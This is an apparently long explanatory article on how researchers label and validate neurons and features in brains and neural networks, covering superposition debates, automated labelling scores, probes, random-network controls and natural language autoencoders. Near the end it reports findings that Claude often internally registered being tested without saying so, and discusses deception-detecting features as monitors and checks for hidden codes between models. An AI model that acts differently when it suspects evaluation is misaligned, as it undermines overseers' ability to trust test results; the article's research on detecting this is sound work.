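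James Haxby and colleagues (2001) questioned whether a local label was appropriate. They showed six people eight categories of pictures, including faces, cats, houses, shoes and scrambled images, and compared the activity patterns from one half of the scans with those from the other. From these patterns, they could identify the correct category in 96% of pairwise comparisons. When they left out the voxels that responded most strongly to the categories being compared, accuracy was still 94%. Information about faces was therefore available well outside the FFA, and a voxel's weaker responses were informative too.

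This shows that regions outside the FFA also contain information about faces, but not that the rest of the brain uses the information from every region that contains it. Mona Spiridon and Kanwisher (2002) found that patterns within the FFA were poor at distinguishing kinds of objects other than faces. In 2006 Doris Tsao and colleagues addressed the problem of mixed voxels by using fMRI to find a face-selective patch in the macaque brain and then recording from single cells inside it. Of the cells that responded to pictures, 97% were selective for faces, so the strong average response in the scan did not come from a few face cells among many others.

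Electrical stimulation provided evidence of a causal role. In 2012 Parvizi and colleagues reported on a man who had electrodes on the surface of his brain as part of his epilepsy treatment. Recordings showed that two sites on his fusiform gyrus responded selectively to faces. When the team passed current between them, he saw the face of the person in front of him change. "You just turned into somebody else," he said. Other objects in the room changed little, and he noticed nothing when the team pretended to stimulate the sites. A later study of ten patients found that stimulation on the right side of the brain distorted faces, while stimulation on the left had mostly simpler visual effects.

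Gerwin Schalk and colleagues (2017) then found that stimulating face-selective sites could make a patient see parts of faces where there were none, for example on a box or a ball. When they stimulated nearby sites that responded to colour, he saw rainbows. These effects match the labels closely and are hard to explain if activity in the face area is only a by-product of seeing a face.

The current affects many cells at once, so these experiments can't show which neurons cause the effect. They also don't show what the cells measure about a face or how later brain areas use those measurements.

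## Examples that activate a unit in an artificial network

Researchers can run an artificial network on a million pictures and read any unit's activation exactly, without having to sort spikes or work with voxels that combine signals from thousands of cells. They still have to decide what the pictures that activate the unit have in common.

OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons in artificial neural networks* (2021) describes the two usual tools for units in image networks. One is to collect the unit's top-activating examples from a dataset. The other, called feature visualization, produces an artificial image that excites the unit as strongly as possible. Researchers start from random noise, calculate how a small change to each pixel would alter the unit's activation *a*, and nudge every pixel in the direction that raises it. They repeat this step many times:

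$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \eta\, \nabla_x a(x)$$

Here *x* is the image, ∇ₓ*a* lists the effect of each pixel on the activation, and *η* is the size of the nudge. A photograph contains many things, any of which could cause the activation. An optimised image contains mostly what excites the unit, but a person may not recognise anything in it, and it usually shows only one of several ways to excite the unit. Neither kind of image shows what leaves the unit inactive, so a label based on them rests almost entirely on examples that activate it.

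### The "Spider-Man" neuron

OpenAI's researchers used both tools on CLIP, the network trained on images and text. They found a neuron that responds to a picture of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man. They compared it to the "Halle Berry" cell in a patient's brain, which also responded to pictures and a written name. Other CLIP neurons respond to particular art styles or to signs that someone has digitally altered a picture. The researchers found most of the neurons they studied easy to interpret.

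The labels "Spider-Man", "spiders" and "things called 'spider'" all fit the three responses, so the variety of those responses doesn't establish which label is right. Testing the neuron on the word "arachnid" would help distinguish a response to the idea of spiders from a response to the name. A picture of Peter Parker in ordinary clothes would test whether the neuron responds to the character without his costume.

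OpenAI described such neurons as extreme examples of "multi-faceted" neurons, which respond to several distinct kinds of input that share a theme. A polysemantic neuron differs only in that the inputs it responds to have no known common theme. Whether a neuron counts as multi-faceted or polysemantic can therefore depend on how hard someone has looked for a theme.

### A neuron for cats and cars

The best-known polysemantic neuron is 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google released in 2014. The name gives the neuron's layer and its number within that layer. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues reported in "Zoom In" (2020) that it responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Images optimised to activate the neuron showed a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. The researchers took this as evidence that the neuron was not responding to some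 subtle property that these things share.

The neuron became a standard illustration of polysemanticity, and superposition became the leading explanation. On this hypothesis, a network that needs more features than it has neurons gives each feature its own direction and lets the directions overlap slightly. Three features can share two neurons, for example, if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

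$$d_1 = (1,\,0), \quad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \quad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

A later part of the network can recover a feature by calculating the activation along its direction and setting negative results to zero. If only feature 1 is present, the two neurons have activations of 1 and 0. The result for feature 1 is 1, and the results for the other two are −½, which become zero. If features 1 and 2 are both present, the result for each is ½ instead of 1. Sharing neurons therefore causes errors only when features occur together, which is uncommon if each is rare. But neither neuron has a simple meaning, since the first responds to all three features and the second to two of them.

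Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a small network that had to store 400 features in 30 neurons. When many features were present at once, the network stored one feature in each neuron and left out the other 370. As the features became rarer, it stored more of them, first at a ratio of four features to three neurons, then three to two, and then two to one.

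Superposition is only one possible cause of polysemantic neurons, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. A network could store two features in two neurons, with room to spare for neither, and still use directions that don't line up with the neurons:

$$n_1 = \frac{f_1 + f_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad n_2 = \frac{f_1 - f_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The network has two neurons for two features and can recover each feature perfectly, yet both neurons respond to both features. A neuron that responds to cats and cars therefore does not by itself show that a network has fewer neurons than features.

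Researchers would do better to study directions in activation space than single neurons. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) reported that explanations of AlexNet, an early image network, were less complete and harder to understand when based on single neurons than when based on principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used a sparse autoencoder to find interpretable directions in a small language model, and much of the field adopted the method.

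### The V-shape label

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), Cammarata, now at the AI interpretability company Goodfire, argued that he and his colleagues had misread the evidence for superposition. In a passage quoted by the newsletter thezvi, he describes opening the familiar grid of images for neuron 4e:55 and asking for the first time what one thing it might be. He concluded that "it's not a cat and car neuron, it's a V-shape neuron". A cat's face narrows towards the chin, and the front of a car seen at an angle also comes to a point.

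Press reports list other images that fit the pattern. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the neuron responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes inhibit it. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that fox faces and V-shaped flames also activate it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that a dobermann's face and a snail's shell do not activate the neuron.

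| Image | Neuron | Prediction of "cat face or car front" | Prediction of "V shape" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox's face | active | wrong, but close | right |
| Nose of a bullet train | active | wrong, but close | right |
| Corner of a pool table | active | wrong | right |
| V-shaped flames | active | wrong | right |
| Snail's shell | inactive | right | right |
| Dobermann's face | inactive | right | unclear |

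The pool table and the flames are the best evidence for the new label, because it is hard to see why a neuron for cats and cars would respond to either. The dobermann is harder to interpret because the breed has a long, narrow muzzle and often pointed ears, so someone who knew only the label "V shape" might well have expected the neuron to respond. If a researcher decides that the face isn't V-shaped only after seeing that the neuron is inactive, the image isn't evidence for the label.

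Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October. HeadTopics, a news aggregator and so not an ideal source, reports that the revised version says the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that they share the V shape. This claim is weaker than "it's not a cat and car neuron", but it fits the older evidence better. If the neuron responded to any V shape, there would be no obvious reason for the optimised images to include eyes and whiskers.

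### Fitting a label or predicting with it

A label that someone thinks of after looking at the images needs a further test, because some wrong labels will fit those images by chance. Suppose a researcher considers 1,000 wrong labels, and each has an even chance of matching the neuron's response to any given image. With eight images, the number of wrong labels that match every response by chance will be about

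$$1{,}000 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^8 \approx 4$$

If the researcher then predicts the responses to six new images, each remaining wrong label has a 1 in 64 chance of matching all six, and the expected number of wrong labels left falls to about 0.06. The calculation is idealised, since real labels overlap and real images aren't independent, but it shows why six predictions made in advance can be better evidence than many more images from the original grid.

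The three press reports don't say whether Cammarata predicted the responses to the pool table, the train and the dobermann or noticed them afterwards. Foxes, pool tables, bullet trains, dobermanns and snails are all categories in ImageNet, the photo collection Google used to train InceptionV1. The examples could therefore have come from the sort of image grid that suggested the label.

A better test would include V-shaped objects that are neither cats nor cars, such as a slice of pizza and a martini glass, along with cats and cars that are not very V-shaped, such as a flat-faced Persian and the rounded front of an old Volkswagen Beetle. The label "V shape" predicts a response only to the first group, and "cat face or car front" only to the second. The revised label is harder to test because it doesn't specify how the neuron should respond to a cat without the V. Researchers would need to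 settle that, and agree on what counts as a V, before looking at the activations.

*Introducing Activation Atlases* describes a similar, earlier test by OpenAI's researchers, who suspected that an image network was using noodles to tell woks from frying pans. They added noodles to the corner of images, which fooled the network 45% of the time. If the noodles had made no difference, the result would have counted against their idea. They tested how the whole network classified images rather than what one unit did, but researchers can test a unit's label in the same way.

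### Recursive generalization

The examples that activate a neuron don't always share a property as simple as a V. Cammarata describes a neuron in a language model that first detected the letters "iy", later also detected "diy", and finally detected "do it yourself". "Diy" contains "iy" and stands for "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each trigger is related to the one before it, but no single property explains all three.

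Cammarata calls this pattern recursive generalization. As training continues, a neuron adds new triggers related to ones it already has. He argues that this explains most remaining cases of apparent polysemanticity. Superposition can also produce a neuron whose examples look unrelated, but the two accounts differ on how the triggers come to share a neuron. Under superposition, two things can share a neuron because they rarely occur together, so knowing one trigger reveals almost nothing about the others. If Cammarata is right, each new trigger should appear later in training than the trigger it grew from, and the two should have something in common.

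Researchers can check this by comparing saved copies of a model from different stages of training. Without that comparison, recursive generalization is almost too easy to apply, because a chain of associations can join nearly any two things. In another passage that thezvi quotes, Cammarata describes a neuron that fired mostly on "pr" but also on strings of apparently random characters in web addresses and on some Bengali. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, but when he decoded the strings he found "pr" words, and translating the Bengali also led back to "pr". This is quite good evidence for the label, because the decoding followed a fixed rule and could easily have produced other letters. A chain whose links the researcher chose freely would be much weaker evidence.

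Cammarata also reports evidence that doesn't depend on labeling any one neuron correctly. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. He trained versions of the same size on the same data, adding architectural improvements that other researchers had since developed to help deep layers learn. In these versions, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Since the number of neurons hadn't changed, it is hard to see how a shortage of them could have made the original layer hard to interpret.

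He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Superposition predicts that each neuron in a smaller network will represent more unrelated features. Instead, neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories, such as cars in general, and those in the larger networks covered particular kinds of car. These results count against superposition as the explanation for InceptionV1 more directly than the new label for 4e:55 does. They still depend on judgements about which neurons are easy to interpret, and a broad category can look like an arbitrary mixture. Ratings by people who didn't know the size of the network would make the comparison more convincing.

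Cammarata also withdraws a second example from "Zoom In", a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into several neurons for dogs. "Zoom In" interpreted this as the network storing the car feature across the dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. He now says that no later neuron uses that combination and he knows of no other published circuit with the right form.

### Ninety per cent with one main job

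Neurons in many recent language models can have strongly positive or strongly negative activations, and Cammarata counts these two "poles" separately. In a preliminary audit of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, he and his colleagues estimated that about 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. Another 7% or so have two related functions, and they did not yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

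Counting poles makes the neurons look simpler than counting whole neurons would. A neuron that was positive for cats and negative for cars would count as two poles with one function each. If 90% of poles have one main function and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81% of neurons have one main function at each pole. The two functions may also differ within a neuron.

Cammarata warns that the figures depend on where researchers draw the line between strong and weak activations and on what they count as one thing. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines, so whether it represents one thing depends on whether those weak responses count. Some of its responses that seemed unrelated occurred because the word "boat" was about to appear. The labelling tool missed this because it looked only at earlier text. Counting only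 strong activations, he judged that about 97% of neurons in small samples he examined more closely were not arbitrary mixtures. He says he doesn't think a single score is very important, and that he restored the figures after early reviewers found the essay hard to judge without them.

Many reports compare the 90% with 1.7%, the share of neurons that an OpenAI project Cammarata started in 2023 counted as interpretable by its most generous measure. That project used automated labels for a much older model, GPT-2 XL, and thezvi points out that the two percentages don't measure the same thing. A fairer comparison uses the same model. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata reexamined a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons with modern AI tools and judged that about 70% had one main meaning. The margin of sampling error is about four percentage points, but the definition of "one main meaning"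 is a much larger source of uncertainty.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay is too loose about what counts as a neuron with a single meaning, according to IBTimes UK. Several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. The "iy" neuron shows why the definition matters. On Cammarata's account, it has one function because its triggers have a common history. But someone who saw only "iy" and "diy" would not predict a response to "do it yourself" from their shared letters. If the label has to list all three, it is much like "cat or car", except that the list has a known explanation.

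In a passage that thezvi quotes, Cammarata says that "polysemanticity is often more a claim about the observer than the neuron". This is surely right, since a person who finds no common property among the examples that activate a neuron may not have looked in the right way. But the claim that a neuron has a single function can also depend on the observer, particularly on how broadly the observer is willing to define that function.

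Other researchers question how much follows from the count, even if it is right. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and thought it made the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internal processing. This figure need not conflict with Cammarata's 90%, because a list of what each neuron responds to leaves out how the neurons work together. Nanda similarly worries in Hindustan Times that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does but will find it hard to guarantee that they understand all of it.

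### The technical paper

Goodfire published the promised companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, on 10 November 2026. In it, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) study a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and replace "one job" with something they can measure. They trace which earlier components drive a neuron and how later ones use its output, then group similar cases into "modes". A neuron can have one mode even if the inputs that activate it look unrelated, provided the network produces and uses the activation in much the same way each time. They report that most neurons have only one mode or one that matters far more than the rest, but accept that some are genuinely polysemantic.

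Their approach partly answers Nanda's objection because it doesn't depend only on whether a person can think of a word for the examples. The paper's appendix includes a neuron for "Colorado" with a rare "tornado" mode. The words have the same ending, and Colorado has tornadoes. Either could explain why the neuron responds to both, but since it is so easy to find two explanations, neither should be accepted without further evidence.

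Weak activations also matter less than their number suggests. When Tigges and colleagues ablated the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's specialised subnetworks, its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. This partly justifies their focus on strong activations when naming a neuron. But an average over many texts can hide large effects in a few unusual situations, which may be the ones a safety researcher cares about most.

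The researchers also tested their descriptions on new text. Given a neuron's description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random passages with 95% accuracy. But random passages are easy negative cases. The description "pets" might do well against random text even if the neuron responded only to cats, and finding the mistake would require passages about dogs. The researchers also used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is an impressive test of positive cases, because the text was written from the description instead of being used to produce it.

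testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, replies that the results depend on which texts the researchers used. The post suggests trying nonsense, attempts to get round a model's safety training, and prompts with invented patterns that the model has to learn as it reads. It also proposes a simple standard for an explanation, which is that it should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt alone would. A label that fails on these inputs might still be accurate for ordinary text, but a developer could not rely on it to reveal unexpected behaviour.

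### What the neuron adds

Two researchers at Anthropic, one of them working through its fellowship programme, approached the question from the output side. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, ask what a neuron contributes to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. As they explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, which tests neurons as tools for safety work, each neuron adds its activation multiplied by one fixed vector:

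$$\text{contribution} = a(x)\, w$$

The input *x* changes the size and sign of the activation *a*, but not the vector *w*. A neuron therefore pushes the model's activations in the same direction whenever its own activation is positive, however varied the inputs that make it positive.

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, is active for a question about a password-cracking program and for a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. The program is called John the Ripper, and the Gospel's author is traditionally known as John. In both cases the neuron adds "John" to what the model is about to write. Judged only by these inputs, the neuron looks like it responds to an arbitrary mixture, and an existing automated description of the inputs that activate it doesn't mention John.

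To see how often neurons add two unrelated concepts at once, Shone and Dunlap interpreted neurons' output vectors with a tool they call the J-lens. They tested these interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. They found such mixtures in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. If unrelated features regularly shared neurons, a neuron that fired for one would often add part of the other as well, so the low figure is evidence against widespread superposition of that kind.

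The finding concerns what neurons add, so it doesn't contradict earlier reports that they respond to unrelated inputs, as the "John" neuron does. The result depends on how well the J-lens reveals what a vector contributes. If the J-lens misses a concept that has no convenient word, a mixture of concepts could be mistaken for a single one.

Researchers could ask the same question about 4e:55. "V shape" would be a better-supported functional label if the later units that help recognise cats, cars and pool tables all used the neuron's signal as evidence of a pointed outline. If only the units for cats and cars used the signal, the neuron's response to pool tables would look more like a false alarm, and the original label would be closer to describing what the neuron does.

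## Labels scored on new inputs and against random controls

The largest autoencoder trained on Claude 3 Sonnet has 34 million features, too many to check by hand. Researchers therefore have language models write the labels and then test them, usually by using each label to predict how its feature will respond to inputs that weren't used to write the label. The score depends on which inputs the researchers choose, and some labels score well even in untrained networks.

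### Writing and scoring a label automatically

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) set out the basic procedure in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. This was the OpenAI project behind the 1.7% figure that many reports compared with Cammarata's 90%. The researchers used GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL in three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads passages that activate the neuron and writes a short label.
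2. GPT-4 then gets only the label and some text, and predicts the neuron's activation at each token.
3. The researchers compare the predictions with the real activations.

The score is the correlation between the two. If *a* is the real activation at token *t*, *s* the predicted one, and a bar marks an average, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(s_t - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar s)^2}}$$

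A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly with the activations, and 0 means that they are no help.

Most labels scored poorly. According to OpenAI's announcement, just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons (about 0.3%) had a label that scored at least 0.8. GPT-4's labels were also worse than those people wrote. Scores rose when GPT-4 thought of possible counterexamples and revised the label after seeing how the neuron responded to them. A neuron whose label scored low may still have a simple role that GPT-4 missed or that no word describes.

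Even a high score supports only a response label, which describes what activates a neuron and leaves out the neuron's effects. Of two neurons that are active on full stops, one might help the model capitalize the next word and the other might help it count sentences, yet both would get the same label and the same score. OpenAI also warned that the labels were "simply describing a correlation" and might fail on unfamiliar kinds of text.

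### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad. It covers all the text that activates the feature, so its recall is high, but it also covers text that doesn't, so its precision is low. The label "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. It has high precision but low recall, because it misses "stop" after "won't".

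EleutherAI considers the correlation score biased towards recall. Suppose activations and predictions are either on or off, and a sample of 1,000 words includes ten activations, five after "don't" and five after "won't". The narrow label finds half of the activations, and its correlation is about 0.7. The broad label gets a perfect 1 if the sample contains no other use of "stop", because the sample then has no text that would reveal the label's mistakes.

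Predicting every token also takes a lot of compute. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) estimates that larger models could have hundreds of millions or even billions of features to explain. A test called detection takes less compute. A language model is given the label and several passages, and it picks the passages it expects to activate the feature. The 95% accuracy that Tigges and colleagues reported came from a test of this kind. For the "stop" feature, passages about bus stops would make the test harder and more informative than random ones.

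People can do the scoring instead, but this costs more. Having three people check each of 50,000 images for a single label costs roughly $600, so evaluating a few thousand neurons can cost $1 million. Evaluations with paid raters therefore usually check only the images that activate a neuron most. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues point out in *Beyond Top Activations* that this makes the results unreliable.

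### Testing each cluster of responses

A single label can also fail because a neuron responds to several things. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* introduced SIEVE in March 2026, a method that proposes labels for each of these things and tests the labels on new images. It first excludes neurons whose strongest activations don't exceed their typical ones by enough to show a clear preference. For each remaining neuron, it takes the 20 images that activate it most, crops them to the part responsible and clusters the crops. CLIP, a network trained on images and text, then picks the two phrases from a fixed list that best match each cluster.

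An image generator makes new pictures from each candidate label. The label's score is the share of these pictures that activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of the images in the original dataset. For one neuron, the method produced the labels "small round beards" and "curly dense coat", both from images that strongly activated it. The first scored 26% and the second 98%, so the method kept only the second.

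Across a standard image network, SIEVE's labels averaged 86%, compared with 58% for the best rival method. The comparison overstates SIEVE's advantage because the researchers discarded labels that scored below average and then recalculated the average. Without this step, SIEVE scored 73%. The test also depends on the image generator. In a network trained on satellite photographs, where the generated pictures looked very different from the real ones, SIEVE scored 75%.

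SIEVE can't detect a label that is too narrow, because every test picture fits the label. If the method proposed "poodle" for a neuron that responds to all dogs, the label would pass the test.

Templeton and colleagues tested the features of Claude 3 Sonnet from the other side, asking whether the labelled concept was present when a feature was active. Claude 3 Opus, a more capable model, rated passages on a four-point scale:

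| Rating | Relation between the label and the text |
|---|---|
| 0 | Irrelevant to the whole passage |
| 1 | Related to the passage, but only vaguely or not near the active words |
| 2 | Loosely related to the active words, or related to the text around them |
| 3 | Clearly identifies the text that activates the feature |

They called this property specificity. It doesn't measure how often the feature stays inactive when the concept is present, so a label that is too broad can score well. For example, the label "bridges" would score well on a feature that activates only for the Golden Gate Bridge, because every passage about the Golden Gate Bridge is also about a bridge. A researcher needs to test both specificity and how often the feature activates when the concept is present to rule out labels that are too narrow or too broad.

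Templeton and colleagues chose features with straightforward interpretations for the ratings and did not present them as typical. They treated a feature's influence on behaviour as a separate claim that needed its own experiments, and said they lacked rigorous methods for judging whether features faithfully capture the model's computations. They also reported that about 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Some of those features may respond to something very rare, but a feature cannot be scored on text that never activates it.

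### The choice of dataset and the strongest examples

A label can pass on new examples and still be wrong if those examples come from the same narrow source. In 2021 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" in BERT, a Google language model. The sentences that most activated a neuron seemed to share a single simple pattern, but the pattern changed when the researchers used a different dataset. Someone with only one dataset would have found a clear label and no sign that it was wrong. The same thing happened with directions in BERT's activation space. The researchers attributed the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to each dataset covering only a small part of the sentences English allows.

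Looking only at the strongest activations causes a similar problem. Suppose a "deception" feature is active on 90% of deceptive passages and 1% of other passages, and that 0.1% of passages are deceptive. In a million passages, the numbers would be

| | Deceptive | Other |
|---|---|---|
| All passages | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Passages that activate the feature | 900 | 9,990 |

The share of activating passages that are deceptive is therefore

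$$\frac{900}{900 + 9{,}990} \approx 8\%$$

Bayes' rule applies here as it did in the brain-imaging examples, but the condition is much rarer. If deceptive passages activate the feature more strongly than the rest, the top 20 examples could all be deceptive, and someone who read only those would miss the other 92%. These might be novels about con artists, articles about fraud, or passages with no obvious connection to deception.

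A balanced test would hide the problem too. With 1,000 passages of each kind, the feature would be active on 900 deceptive passages and ten others, so about 99% of activations would be correct. A developer who used the same feature to monitor ordinary conversations, where deception is much rarer, would get about eleven false alarms for every correct one. For half of the alarms to be correct, the feature would have to be active on fewer than one in 1,000 of the other passages. The developer could count only strong activations as alarms, but would miss more of the deception.

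Rare concepts make human ratings unreliable for the same reason. If a concept appears in one image in 1,000 and raters wrongly report it in 1% of the others, mistaken reports will outnumber correct ones by about ten to one.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether neurons respond to everything their labels describe and nothing else. Even the best-scoring labels GPT-4 wrote for GPT-2 XL neurons had a precision of 0.64, where 1 would be perfect.

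### Did the network learn it, or did the probe?

Researchers train a probe on labelled activations to predict, for example, whether each word is a noun or a verb, and then test it on new text. A high score may mean that the network's activations represent parts of speech, or that the probe identified individual words from the activations and memorised that "table" is usually a noun.

In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a control task to test whether a probe is reading information from the network or memorising the answers itself. They gave every word an arbitrary tag and used it each time the word appeared. "Table" might always get tag 7, for example, and "run" tag 12. The tags mean nothing, so the network can't have learned them, and the probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which tag. The useful measure is how much better the probe does on the real task than on the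 control task.

Suppose a complex probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 92% on the arbitrary tags, while a simpler probe scores 96% and 70%. The simpler probe is better evidence about the network, despite its slightly lower accuracy on parts of speech, because it is much less able to memorise. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments on the language model ELMo, probes on the first layer identified parts of speech slightly more accurately than probes on the second, but the gap between accuracy on parts of speech and on the arbitrary tags was considerably larger for the second layer. It was therefore unclear which layer represents parts of speech better.

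A control task shows what the probe can memorise, but not whether training put the information into the activations. Even an untrained network passes on some information about its input, so researchers also run the same probe on a network with the same structure and random weights.

Neither control shows whether the network uses the information. *Beyond the Black Box* trained probes on SAE features to predict whether an AI agent needed a tool. The researchers then set important features to zero and ran the probe again. A change in the prediction shows that the probe relied on those features, but the agent's decision may have depended on something else. The researchers acknowledge this and leave testing the agent's decision to future work.

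### The dead salmon

In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found voxels whose activity seemed related to the task, because it ran so many tests. If a researcher accepts one false positive in every 1,000 tests and tests 50,000 voxels separately, about 50 will look active by chance. Correcting for the number of tests removes the effect.

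*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers who study neural networks often make similar mistakes. It describes an experiment that ran 300 sentences from film reviews through an untrained BERT model with random weights, which could not have learned anything about sentiment. Many correlations between the model's activations and whether a review was positive still passed the usual threshold for statistical significance. A simple probe also predicted the sentiment better than chance.

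Correcting for the number of tests would probably remove the correlations, but the probe's success is harder to dismiss as chance. Reviews that contain "dreadful" differ from reviews that contain "delightful", and some of that difference survives even in a random network's calculations. Comparing the probe with one on a random network, rather than with random guessing, reveals this.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers run their whole analysis on randomised versions of a network and report how the trained network compares. If training made no difference, for instance, a trained network would score higher than all of 99 random ones only 1 time in 100. For probes, the comparison eliminated some false discoveries and made many of the remaining effects much smaller. For narrower tests, researchers can randomise one part of the network to see whether the result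 depends on that part, or use a partly trained copy to see when in training the result appears.

### Labels for features in random networks

Thomas Heap and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of language models with random weights and ran an automated labelling procedure on the resulting features. The labels scored about as well as those for trained models. A high average score is therefore not enough to show that an autoencoder has found features the model learned.

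This can happen because different words enter a random network as different lists of numbers, so an autoencoder can find directions that respond to particular words. "The word 'file'" may be an accurate response label for one of these directions, but its accuracy would not show that the network had learned to represent files or that the direction did anything useful.

Average scores also appear to hide a real difference between trained and randomised models. When Bricken and colleagues compared their small trained model with a randomised one in 2023, many of the randomised model's features responded to a single token. Others responded to apparently arbitrary parts of a recognisable context, such as computer code, and the researchers could not find sensible labels for them. So a feature that responds to the same idea in several languages is much better evidence of learning than one that responds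 to a single word, even if their labels score the same.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls beating a random network "a low bar" and treats it as a more fundamental problem that several incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well. A random control can't solve this problem, because rival labels such as "suffering" and "negative event" could both predict a feature's activations far better than they predict those of a random direction.

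### Training a model to describe activations

All of these methods give a feature one label and apply it to every input. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, published by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues in May 2026, instead introduces a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes a model's activations at one layer and one token in a few short paragraphs. One language model, the verbaliser, receives the activations and writes the description. A second, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activations from the description alone.

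Both begin as copies of the model under study. The researchers first train them on summaries of text by Claude Opus 4.5, whom they ask to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at that point. They then reward the verbaliser for descriptions that let the reconstructor succeed. They measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

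Here *h* is the real list of activations, *ĥ* is the reconstruction, and *h̄* is the average over many texts. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The NLAs reached 0.3 to 0.4 after training on the summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training.

Reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to identify the activations, but not that it describes them truthfully. Similarly, a library's shelf mark identifies a book without describing its contents. Šekrst and Geld (2026) make this objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, and an earlier result supports it. Slava Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method, found that a description could identify the right activations among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Yet *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that simple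 linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. Chalnev concluded that the high figure mostly confirmed that the two models worked together, not that the descriptions were good.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that their training doesn't require truthful or even readable descriptions, and they checked for several possible problems, including whether the two models had developed a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French reduced the reconstruction score only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

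The researchers also used descriptions to make predictions that they could check by other means. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions kept mentioning Russian long before the answer began, so the researchers suspected faulty training examples with translated questions and untranslated answers. They later found such examples. This is good evidence for that description because the reconstruction test did not guarantee that the faulty data existed.

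Other checks concerned whether Claude suspected it was being tested. The descriptions mentioned a test in 4% of transcripts from ordinary coding work. For each of ten of the 16 evaluations, they mentioned one in more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those ten, Claude never mentioned a test in its answers. Rewriting evaluations to look more realistic tended to reduce how often the descriptions mentioned a test. These results suggest that the descriptions track something real, but they can't measure how strongly the model suspects a test.

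### False descriptions

Many individual claims in the descriptions are wrong. For example, given a text about Korean historical records, an NLA might name a source that the text never mentions. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that for Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a text's theme were accurate, compared with 28% of claims about people or other named things and 24% of claims about details. Claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading descriptions for repeated themes. They could check only claims about the text, and claims about what the model is thinking may be either more reliable or less reliable than those.

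Removing a true claim from a description tends to harm reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the effect is too noisy to identify which claims are false. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) likewise judges faithfulness claim by claim, because one overall reconstruction score can't show which parts of a description to believe.

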